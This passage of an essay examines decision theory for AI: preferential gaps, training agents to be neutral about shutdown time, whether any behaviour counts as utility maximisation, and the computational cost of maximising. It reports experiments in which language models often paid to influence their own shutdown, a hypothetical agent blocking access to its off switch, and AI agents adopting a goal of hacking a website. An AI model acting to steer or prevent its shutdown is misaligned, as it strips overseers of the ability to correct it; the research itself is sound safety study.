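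But an agent could be invulnerable because it had filled in the gaps in its preferences. Each time it turns down an option, the rule limits what it can choose later, and after enough choices it might behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the hay arbitrarily and might pick the water next time.

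An agent may also learn that what it took for a final outcome leads to further choices. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if these choices involve no new options. If new options do appear, some trammelling can occur, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises the agent meets, its choice will remain arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. With two classes, for example, it can always choose either the best option in one or the best in the other.

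That limit applies only where the options sort neatly into classes, and the careers in the earlier example don't. A very well-paid accounting job is comparable to ordinary accounting and to music, but those two aren't comparable to each other. Petersen also leaves out cases that combine unforeseen choices with chance events, and describes his argument about known choices as conceptual rather than formal.

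Wentworth, in an exchange below the post, was not persuaded that this was enough. He said that controlling an AI depends on how it behaves, not on which plans were acceptable to it at the start. An agent that picks a plan at random and then pursues it as though it had complete preferences has done all its trammelling at once. If it has no preference between plans in which people press its off switch and plans in which they don't, it might pick one where the switch is never pressed, and then stop anyone from reaching it.

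Petersen answered that the rule was never meant to keep an AI safe on its own, and that the agent's gaps do show up in its behaviour. An agent with gaps will never take A when it can choose from A, A+ and B, but neither will an agent that is indifferent between A+ and B. If the options are A+, B and B+, however, the indifferent agent would always take B+, while the agent with a gap would sometimes take A+. This difference doesn't settle Wentworth's question of whether a very capable agent that follows the rule in a rich environment would keep turning down chances to influence its off switch. Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with the other conditions a safe agent would need.

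### Agents trained to have a gap

Thornley wants to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it safer. An AI that prefers to run for longer has a reason to resist being switched off, and one that prefers to stop sooner has a reason to get itself switched off. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have one of these preferences, but they all assume completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent would prefer a good hour's work to a bad hour's work, but would have no preference between any hour's work and any day's work.

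The agent's lack of preference between any hour and any day must be a gap rather than indifference. If the agent were indifferent between every hour and every day, it would also have to be indifferent between a good hour and a bad one.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function to train such agents. They count an agent as preferring one trajectory if it always chooses it, and as having no preference if it chooses at random. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, without being able to remember or observe which lengths it chose before. Each time it collects a coin worth c, its reward is

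λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

In this formula, i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory and the best long one equally rewarding at the start. The other factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose long in round 1 gets a factor of about 0.95 if it chooses long again in round 2, and about 1.05 if it switches to short. After 31 long trajectories in a row, the factors are about 0.2 for long and 5.1 for short.

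The agent would do best by alternating between lengths, but it can't, because every round looks the same to it. It can instead choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that earns the highest expected reward does this.

They tested the reward function on very simple agents that moved around small grids collecting coins. Each grid also had a button that delayed shutdown by a few steps. The agents learned to press the button about half the time and to collect the right coins whether or not they pressed it, but each agent trained in only one grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given how long a run it had chosen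 before shutdown. They measured neutrality by how random the agent's choice of run length was, with 0 meaning it always chose the same length in a given grid and 1 meaning it split evenly between two lengths.

On the test grids, agents trained in the ordinary way with two standard algorithms scored 0 for neutrality, and 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms. An agent that split its choices 79 to 21 in every grid would score about 0.75 for neutrality. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so the new agents were probably more useful on the test grids because some randomness kept them from memorising the training grids.

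The team also trained language models, and reran these experiments for an October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* after finding that the order of the options had distorted some early results. Each question described a task and asked the model when it wanted to be shut down and how well it wanted to do the work. For example, the model could run for 50,000 steps and produce an analysis that scored 5 or 3, or run for 100,000 steps and produce one that scored 9 or 7. A model with the intended preferences would choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and never pick the 3 or the 7. On new kinds of tasks, the four trained models mostly did this, with usefulness of at least 0.99.

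Real agents can seldom choose when they are shut down, but they might be able to change the probability of being shut down at a given time. So the team also asked models questions about changing these probabilities. For example, a model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, with work that scores 9. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but its work will then score only 1 if it is shut down early or 7 if it is shut down late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would write it. A model that was neutral about length would refuse, because its work would score two points lower whenever shutdown came. The models had no training on these questions.

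The table compares the same models after ordinary training and after training with the new reward. The last two columns show how often the models paid to influence their shutdown, first on the main test and then on a test where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Neutrality | Paid to influence shutdown | Paid when the gain was small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
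| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The training clearly created a gap in the simple choices, and some of it carried over to the gambles. The training doesn't seem to have just made the models erratic. When influencing shutdown improved their work and required no sacrifice, they did it at least 95% of the time, and when it required a sacrifice and lowered the expected score as well, they did it at most 8% of the time. But on the main test, all four models still made a sacrifice to influence their shutdown in about two-thirds of cases or more, so none came close to the neutrality Thornley's proposal calls for.

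Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usefulness score doesn't show how much value an agent loses by being neutral, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. In the example with the analysis, a perfectly neutral model would average 7 and an ordinary one would get 9, yet both would have a usefulness score of 1. If the longer run could produce something worth 100, the neutral model would still choose it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

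The objection shows that gaps can harm whoever owns the AI. The agent has lost nothing by its own preferences, since it doesn't prefer the 9 to the 5. The owner's loss should be smaller when the agent can't simply choose how long it runs. According to Thornley's theory, a neutral agent facing uncertainty acts roughly like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. Such an agent could plan, weigh risks and work hard, and would fall short mainly on tasks where it ought to keep itself running.

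The experiments test that prediction only on an easy task. The language models only had to notice that one score was higher than another, which they could do almost perfectly before training. The team plans to test agents that operate computers and carry out longer tasks. For now, Petersen's theorems are the better evidence that gaps are compatible with good decisions, because they show that an agent with gaps can still avoid every dominated strategy it can foresee.

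## Whether any behaviour can be described as utility maximisation

Money pumps are meant to exploit agents that don't maximise expected utility, which presupposes that such agents could exist. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that in one sense they couldn't, because whatever a system does, some utility function ranks exactly that behaviour highest. If so, the prediction that advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser can't be wrong, but it gives no information about what the AI will do.

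### A utility function for twitching

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it can twitch left or right once a second, and over three seconds it goes left, left, right. A utility function could give one point for each second in which the robot's twitch matches this sequence. Left, left, right scores 3 and every other sequence scores less, so the robot has maximised its utility.

The function can also cover what the robot would have done in other circumstances. If it would have twitched right on seeing a cat, the function gives the point for twitching right in histories that include a cat. In general, for each history h and action a, u(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise. If the robot twitches at random, the function gives the point for any twitch the robot might make.

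The construction needs to be corrected so that the function gives no points after the first departure from the robot's actual behaviour. Suppose the robot's habits take it over a cliff in the third second, after which it can earn nothing. Under the original function, a maximiser would give up one point to avoid the cliff and then collect points for years. With the correction, the construction can describe any system as a utility maximiser, including a thermostat.

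*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarises the argument that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, in the rough sense of consistently making certain results more likely. The reply accepts this argument as sound but argues that it misses a connection between the axioms and goals.

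Shah wanted to show that an agent isn't necessarily dangerous just because it maximises utility. The twitching robot is just as much a utility maximiser as Omohundro's chess robot, but it doesn't gather resources or resist anyone. The robots differ in what their utility functions reward, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't determine.

### Apple, banana, carrot, apple

Bales uses the same point to reject Informativeness, the premise that the coherence argument's conclusion helps us predict what an AI will do. His example is an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It seems to have circular preferences, and it has lost three pennies. But the cycle disappears if each outcome includes a date. Suppose the agent has these utilities, and a penny is worth 0.1:

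| Item held | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent gets 1 if it refuses every trade and keeps its apple, 0.9 if it stops at the banana, and 1.8 if it stops at the carrot. If it makes all three trades, it gets 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, the most it can get. The apparent money pump therefore gave the agent what it wanted in return for its payments.

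People have the kind of preferences that dated utilities describe, even if such utilities look like a trick here. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come home. They end up where they started with less money, yet the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. So we can't rescue the theory just by banning preferences about the path an agent takes.

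Bales notes that even if we limited the utility functions an AI could have, the theory would still fit any behaviour if we could attribute any beliefs to the AI. For example, a chess program that resigns every game could be described as wanting to lose, or as wanting to win and believing that resigning is how to win.

### How an agent with gaps can both maximise and fail to

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, then so does the behaviour of an agent with preferential gaps. This seems to contradict Thornley's claim that such an agent can fail to be a utility maximiser.

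The person with a gap between music (B) and accounting has that gap whether accounting pays the usual salary (A) or slightly more (A+). If offered each pair many times, they always choose A+ over A, but they sometimes choose music and sometimes accounting when both are available. No utilities for the three options fit this pattern, because A and A+ would both need the same utility as B, while A+ would need a higher utility than A.

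A utility function can fit all of the person's choices if we count "music, when the alternative was A" and "music, when the alternative was A+" as different outcomes. It can give the first the same utility as A and the second the same utility as A+, with A+ higher than A. The person then maximises a function of careers together with the alternatives on offer, even though they maximise no function of careers alone.

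Whether a utility function fits also depends on how much behaviour we are describing. If the person faces the choice only once and takes music over A, a function that ranks music higher fits, and so does one that ranks them equally. The mismatch appears only in what the person would do across many possible offers, and no single run of behaviour includes all of them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms likewise concern an agent's preferences between every two lotteries, including pairs it will never face.

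If outcomes are whole histories, some of those pairs can't be offered. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that two different actions then lead to lotteries with no outcomes in common, because each history includes the action taken. Independence needs a common outcome, such as the 89% chance of $1 million in the first pair of Allais options. But "$1 million after playing safe" and "$1 million after gambling" are different histories, so the agent's actual choices can never violate the axiom.

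Defenders of the coherence argument therefore have to describe outcomes the same way throughout. If they treat an apple as the same outcome however the agent got it, the agent in Bales's example loses money, and it is an open question whether advanced AI would do the same. If they treat whole histories as outcomes, every AI is a utility maximiser, but then no series of trades can prove that an agent has lost anything.

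### Looking coherent and being coherent

Grace thinks the triviality argument focuses too much on how an agent looks from outside. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what the $5 membership already provided.

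An observer could say that the program simply likes that sequence of purchases. But suppose the mechanisms that produce its choices favour both better memberships and saving money, but weigh the two differently in each comparison. Then the program is wasting money by its own standards, so it or its developers have a reason to fix those mechanisms, and its behaviour will change. On this view, coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs.

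Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objects in the comments that nobody has explained what those real preferences are. Grace says in a note that she isn't sure what should count as a real preference, but suggests it could be something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. As Ngo says, this again defines preferences by behaviour.

Ngo compares expected utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about such games, and real people do die if they are hurt badly enough, but that doesn't mean people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might, but thought it would be a bad guide to designing an artificial liver. Similarly, utilities might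 help us predict an AI's choices but be a poor basis for designing its internal workings.

Ngo is right that the definitions are missing. In September 2026, Levine still wrote that a mathematical theory would need to provide definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs. But a concept can be useful before anyone has defined it exactly, as temperature was.

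Shah and Grace disagreed less than it first seemed. In the same comments, Shah accepted that if an AI already has goals in some weak sense, considerations of coherence could push it to pursue them more consistently, though he didn't know how strongly. But he denied that mathematics alone can show that an intelligent system has goals at all. For example, he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

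### Utilities over states of the world

One way to give the claim content is to let utilities depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how it came about. The behaviour of the agent in Bales's example then can't be defended as utility maximisation, because the agent ends up with an apple and three fewer pennies.

Yudkowsky relies on a similar restriction in his reply to Shah. He says that almost any training environment that grades later results will penalise an AI for going round in circles. An AI could in theory prefer histories with circular trades above everything else, but he says training would eliminate such preferences. As evidence, he cites an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Levine writes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent. Yudkowsky thinks that agents with arbitrary preferences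 about each small decision would have been too incoherent to succeed.

This is a real reason to expect AI systems to care about results, but it comes from how people train them, not from a theorem about preferences. Shah has said that people are likely to build goal-directed AI, and that his argument shows only that this premise is necessary. Training also removes only the circles that lower the grade, so an AI could go on wasting something its developers didn't measure.

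Taken strictly, the restriction also rules out too much. Someone who wants to play a song from beginning to end wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely remembering the rest. The world at that moment might look the same either way, so no function of states can represent what they want. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) makes a similar point about machines. Scoring the final state is enough for programs that play games such as backgammon, but in many other tasks the whole course of events matters, and some tasks never end.

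The restriction also rules out too little, because the world is never in exactly the same state twice. When Bales's agent gets its apple back, the agent is slightly older and remembers the trades. So someone has to decide which differences to ignore. One suggestion is to treat two histories as the same outcome unless the difference between them might affect how some process trains or selects agents. Which random pattern a robot twitches in is unlikely to affect any such process, so this rule excludes the twitching robot's utility function but allows a preference for playing whole songs.

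Letting utilities cover actions as well as results would also let designers build in rules. For example, a trading program could get one point for copying whatever trade a pure profit-maximiser would make, if that trade is legal, and one point for doing nothing if it isn't. This program would be a utility maximiser that never breaks the law for money. By contrast, Bales mentions a function that gives one point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, which would give a capable AI the motives of Omohundro's robot. Utility functions can assign value to much more than resources, so predictions that an AI would seize resources depend on which kind of function it has.

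### Simple utility functions

Another way to give the claim content is to require that the utility function be simple. If a robot makes 100 random twitches, its utility function has to list all 100, so the function is no shorter than a record of the twitches. If a robot returns to its charger from anywhere on a floor of 10,000 squares, one short function that values being at the charger accounts for its route from every square.

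*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) builds this idea into Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The probability that a system s has utility function u is proportional to

P(u) × P(s | u).

The first factor is smaller for functions that take more symbols to write in a programming language, so it is small for the list of twitches. The second is larger if s satisfies u very well, and smaller if many other systems would satisfy it equally well. It is therefore small for a function that gives every outcome the same utility. That function is extremely simple, but every possible system maximises it, so s maximising it is hardly any evidence that s has it.

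Simplicity doesn't separate goals from habits, though. A program that always takes the first option on a list maximises a very simple function, but few people would say it was pursuing a goal. And a person's real values might be too complicated to pass a test of simplicity. Bales suggests that advanced AI might have simple functions because they are easier to compute with, and because successful agents may generally be biased towards simplicity. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from either how simple the functions would be.

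In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried a related test that doesn't measure length. It applies to policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. The test measures how much more likely a policy is to result from optimising for a randomly chosen reward function than from picking a policy at random. In one version, the reward function is sparse, meaning that only a few situations carry any reward.

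Researchers generated 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four possible actions. They computed the best policy for random rewards in half of the worlds and used a random policy in the other half. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed did this less and tended to reach states with more options.

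### Predicting new choices

The most useful test is whether a utility function fitted to some of an agent's choices predicts others. Oscar_Cunningham's fruit shopper passes, because the function that fits their ordinary purchases also predicts what they will buy when they already have oranges at home. The dated utilities in Bales's example fail, because a function built from Monday's trades doesn't predict Tuesday's. An agent can pass even if its goals are complex or depend on the past. Researchers can check whether each AI system passes instead of assuming it will, as some have done by fitting utility functions to language models' choices.

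MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea of prediction into a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. To measure how far the mouse is pursuing cheese:

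1. Choose a utility function to test, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how mice of every level of skill would behave if they were pursuing that goal and were otherwise as random as possible. Such a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures its skill. If β is 0, it moves at random. As β grows, the probability approaches 1.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.
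4. Score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the score for guessing at random, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, because the best β shrinks to match. If we don't know what the mouse wants, we can repeat the calculation for a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score.

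The choice of that class determines whether the measure is trivial. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for any utility function that depends only on whether it gets the cheese. But if the function can also depend on which way the mouse moves, one that rewards going left predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly, and the score rises to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the policy's own actions. They therefore think it wouldn't be very informative to measure how far a language model pursues goals defined by the text it writes. They avoid the problem by measuring goals over things other than actions, such as where an agent ends up.

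They also tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff. When they made an agent act at random more often, its score fell. When they made the goal region larger, an agent with the best possible policy scored lower for pursuing it, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. A more serious weakness is that the measure covers only the situations an agent gets into. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. A high score in training therefore wouldn't guarantee that the same goal would predict an AI's behaviour in new situations.

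Behavioural measures can also make a lack of skill look like a lack of purpose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b find its way to a goal square on a grid. It made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, though it had the same goal throughout. In one test, they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. We can't determine from its moves alone whether the model treated the key as a goal in itself or as a means to something else.

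This is Bales's problem of unknown beliefs again, and the researchers made some progress on it by looking inside the network. They trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the model's own position and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map and these plans. Researchers can therefore judge a move by what the model seems to believe, as well as by where the walls really are. That limits how freely an observer can invent beliefs to explain its moves, at least for a task this small.

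### What each side can still claim

The triviality argument weakens both sides of the dispute over AI. If a utility function can cover whole histories, every possible machine has one, so the claim that advanced AI will have a utility function is true but uninformative, and the claim that it won't is false. Similarly, chaosmage's claim that people have no utility function is true of functions over things like money and careers, but false of functions over complete lives described in every detail.

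Even if any behaviour can be described as utility maximisation, that does not affect claims about explicit maximisers, because whether a system stores and compares utilities is a fact about how it works. Redescribing the drone's behaviour cannot add costs to its decision diagram.

To make a useful prediction about an as-if maximiser, we have to specify which outcomes its utilities cover and give some reason to expect an AI to have preferences of that kind. Bales sees this as a serious problem for the coherence argument, which was attractive because it seemed to let us predict the behaviour of advanced AI from very few assumptions. He suggests that once we know enough about an AI's goals to make a useful prediction, that knowledge may be more informative than the fact that the AI maximises expected utility.

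## What utility maximisation costs to compute

Even if we know an AI's utility function exactly, the AI may be unable to work out which option has the highest expected utility, because the calculation takes too long. This is the best argument that AI *cannot* maximise expected utility, since it applies to every AI design.

The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of facts an AI tracks and the number of steps it plans. If it keeps track of 300 yes-or-no facts, it has to allow for 2³⁰⁰ possible states of the world, or about 10⁹⁰. If it chooses among ten actions at each of thirty steps, it has 10³⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 30,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more facts, or three more steps, in the same time.

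A problem with many possible solutions can still be easy to solve. Suppose an AI decides which of 300 research proposals to fund, and each has a positive or negative value that doesn't depend on which others are funded. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible sets of proposals, but the AI can find the best one with 300 checks, by looking at each proposal separately and choosing those with a positive value.

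The problem becomes much harder when the choices interact. Suppose instead that each funded proposal is worth one point, but some pairs clash, and funding both proposals in a clashing pair subtracts two points. Whether the AI should fund one proposal then depends on which others it funds, and nobody has published a method that quickly finds the best set in every case.

### Why as-if maximisers have the same problem

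Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The problem of the clashing proposals is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, no tractable procedure picks the action with the highest expected utility in every situation, as *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) points out.

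One might hope that an as-if maximiser could avoid the problem, because it needn't calculate any utilities. The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford made a similar suggestion about people, who might act as if they had done rational calculations in the same way that birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that intractability belongs to the task of matching situations to choices, not to one way of carrying it out. A system that always made the right choice would have solved the problem somehow. They consider several ways it might do so:

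- It could use a physical process that isn't computation. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles solve an NP-hard problem about connecting points with the shortest possible network, but those claims have not held up.
- It could work unconsciously, or as a neural network does. That is still an algorithm, so it has the same limits.
- It could look up answers that evolution or learning worked out in advance. The drone tables do this for nearly 90 million encounters each, but a table that covered every combination of 300 facts would need 10⁹⁰ rows.
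- It could use rules of thumb. But then it would choose differently from a maximiser in infinitely many cases, so it wouldn't be an as-if maximiser.

The argument depends on P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). A related result lends it some support. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

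Van Rooij and colleagues go too far when they say that every algorithm for an NP-hard problem needs exponential time. That doesn't follow from P ≠ NP. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) also reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP about how long such problems take. The argument requires only that the time grows faster than any polynomial, which can still make large problems impractical. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than an exponential, but it is about 10³⁰ when n is 10,000.

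The argument also assumes that the AI's utility function is fixed in advance. An AI could always make choices that fit *some* utility function by adopting an easier one. In the funding problem, it could count only the number of proposals funded. Its choices would satisfy all four axioms, but it would fund all 300 proposals, however badly they clashed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a general version of this trade-off, from a result by the economist Modibo Camara. For some simple classes of utility function, an agent can satisfy the axioms in polynomial time. For a large class of others it can't, so it must either settle for approximate maximisation or satisfy the axioms by giving up on even approximately maximising its original utility function. An AI with complicated aims may therefore make better decisions in practice if it is slightly inconsistent.

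### Coarser descriptions, approximation and familiar cases

Bales accepts that exact maximisation is intractable if an agent describes the world finely enough, but doesn't think this settles the matter, because the agent could describe the world more coarsely. In the funding problem, it could group the 300 proposals into 15 programmes and fund or reject each programme as a whole, which leaves only 32,768 combinations to check. But it could then no longer drop a single proposal that clashed with many others. Bales acknowledges that an agent using a coarser description ignores details that may matter.

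Bales also suggests that an AI could approximate a maximiser, so that expected utility theory would still be a good, if imperfect, model of it. Whether an AI can do this depends on the problem. Suppose no proposals clash, but each has a cost and a value, and the AI has a fixed budget. Finding the best set is still NP-hard, but known algorithms get within 1% of the best possible value in polynomial time. When proposals clash, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the best possible score, unless P = NP.

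Van Rooij and colleagues think the second kind of problem is much more common. They distinguish three meanings of "approximately right": a choice that resembles the best one, a choice that is nearly as good, or a choice that is very likely to be the best one. For many NP-hard problems, guaranteeing any of these is intractable too. The same difficulty affects an agent's beliefs. Computing the probability of an event in a network of causes that influence one another is NP-hard, whether exactly or approximately. So anyone who claims that an AI would approximate has to show that the particular problem allows it.

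But these results all concern guarantees for every possible case, and an AI may never meet the hard ones. Suppose only 12 of the 300 proposals clash with anything. The AI can fund the other 288, try all 4,096 combinations of the 12, and find the best set almost instantly. The time grows exponentially with the number of proposals involved in clashes, but not with the total number of proposals. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend looking for restrictions of this kind, and compare them to the conditions in which birds can fly, which include ordinary winds but not exceptional storms.

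This gives "as if" an unproblematic meaning. An agent can choose exactly as a maximiser would in normal conditions, even if it chooses differently in others. Bales similarly suggests that an AI might act like a maximiser in the situations it is most likely to meet, or in those where someone is most likely to exploit it. So the complexity results refute the claim that an advanced AI with complicated aims would be an as-if maximiser in every situation, but leave open the possibility that it would come close in most of the situations it meets. Coming close also takes computing power that the AI could have used for something else.

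### Utilities without an upper limit

Some agents can't calculate expected utility even with unlimited time, because the sum has no finite value. The best-known example is a game that gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

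*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that the problem affects every choice made by a certain kind of ideal agent. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The agent gives some probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could produce, and a program can calculate a minimum for each of these probabilities.
- The agent's utility depends on the whole sequence of things it perceives.
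- The utility has no upper limit, and for any number, however large, a program can find a series of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, because short programs can describe enormous numbers. Changing "a million" to "a million to the power of a million" takes only a little more code, so it makes an environment only somewhat less probable, but it can increase the utility by a far larger factor. De Blanc shows that in infinitely many environments, the utility is at least 1 divided by the probability. Each of these environments adds at least 1 to the sum, as in the game, so the sum can't be finite. If utility has no lower limit either, the losses also add up to infinity, and expected utility is undefined.

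Such an agent couldn't use expected utility to choose between any two policies, even between taking care and being reckless. The function Bales mentions, which gives a point for every chess game won without limit, is the sort that causes this problem. Putting a limit on utility solves it. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000, a group of possibilities with a total probability of one in a million can add at most 0.001 to expected utility.

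The theorem is therefore a good reason not to combine an unbounded utility function with a mind that takes every computable possibility seriously, as AIXI does. It doesn't count against agents that have bounded utilities or consider only a limited number of hypotheses. De Blanc also questions the second assumption, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

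### Valuing events instead of whole worlds

A utility function can also be bounded and still be impossible to compute. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) gives the example of an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program could try to calculate the utility of a complete history by reading it one day at a time. If it finds a day when the agent presses the button, it can stop and return 10. But if there is no such day, it will go on reading forever, because however far it has read, the agent might still press the button later.

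Demski uses the example to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's utility function applies to complete physical descriptions of the universe, and a program must be able to calculate it to any desired accuracy. This excludes preferences that seem to make sense, such as the one about the button, though the view is natural if one imagines the utility function as a part of the agent that scores possible worlds.

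Demski's alternative comes from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values directly to events, such as "I press the button some day". An event doesn't have to describe the whole world. The only requirement is that an event's value is the average of the values of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to pressing it on day 2, and so on. The chance that it ever presses the button is 1/2, and its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. If day 1 passes without a press, the chance falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, they fall to 1/5 and −6. Each of these calculations is easy, although no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. The agent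 can also calculate that pressing the button now is worth 10, so it would press it straight away.

Because Jeffrey and Bolker's approach assigns value to events, it also lets an agent value people's happiness directly, without first settling what the world is made of. An agent that scored physical descriptions would need a way to find everything it cared about, such as people and their happiness, in a list of particles.

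A critical review below the essay shows that the approach doesn't always make the calculation possible. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent will press the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Anyone can work out whether the agent presses the button on day n by running the program for n steps. But the chance that the agent ever presses the button is the chance that a random program eventually stops, which no algorithm can calculate.

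Demski's preferred version therefore requires less. It uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as they aren't too easy to exploit with a series of bets. If waiting had some benefit, the agent could still go wrong by putting off pressing the button for ever, while always believing that it would eventually press it.

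This is an argument against one view of how an agent would maximise expected utility, not against maximising it, which is why Demski calls the case orthodox. It also answers the objection that no machine could maximise expected utility because none could evaluate a whole universe.

### Deciding well with less calculation

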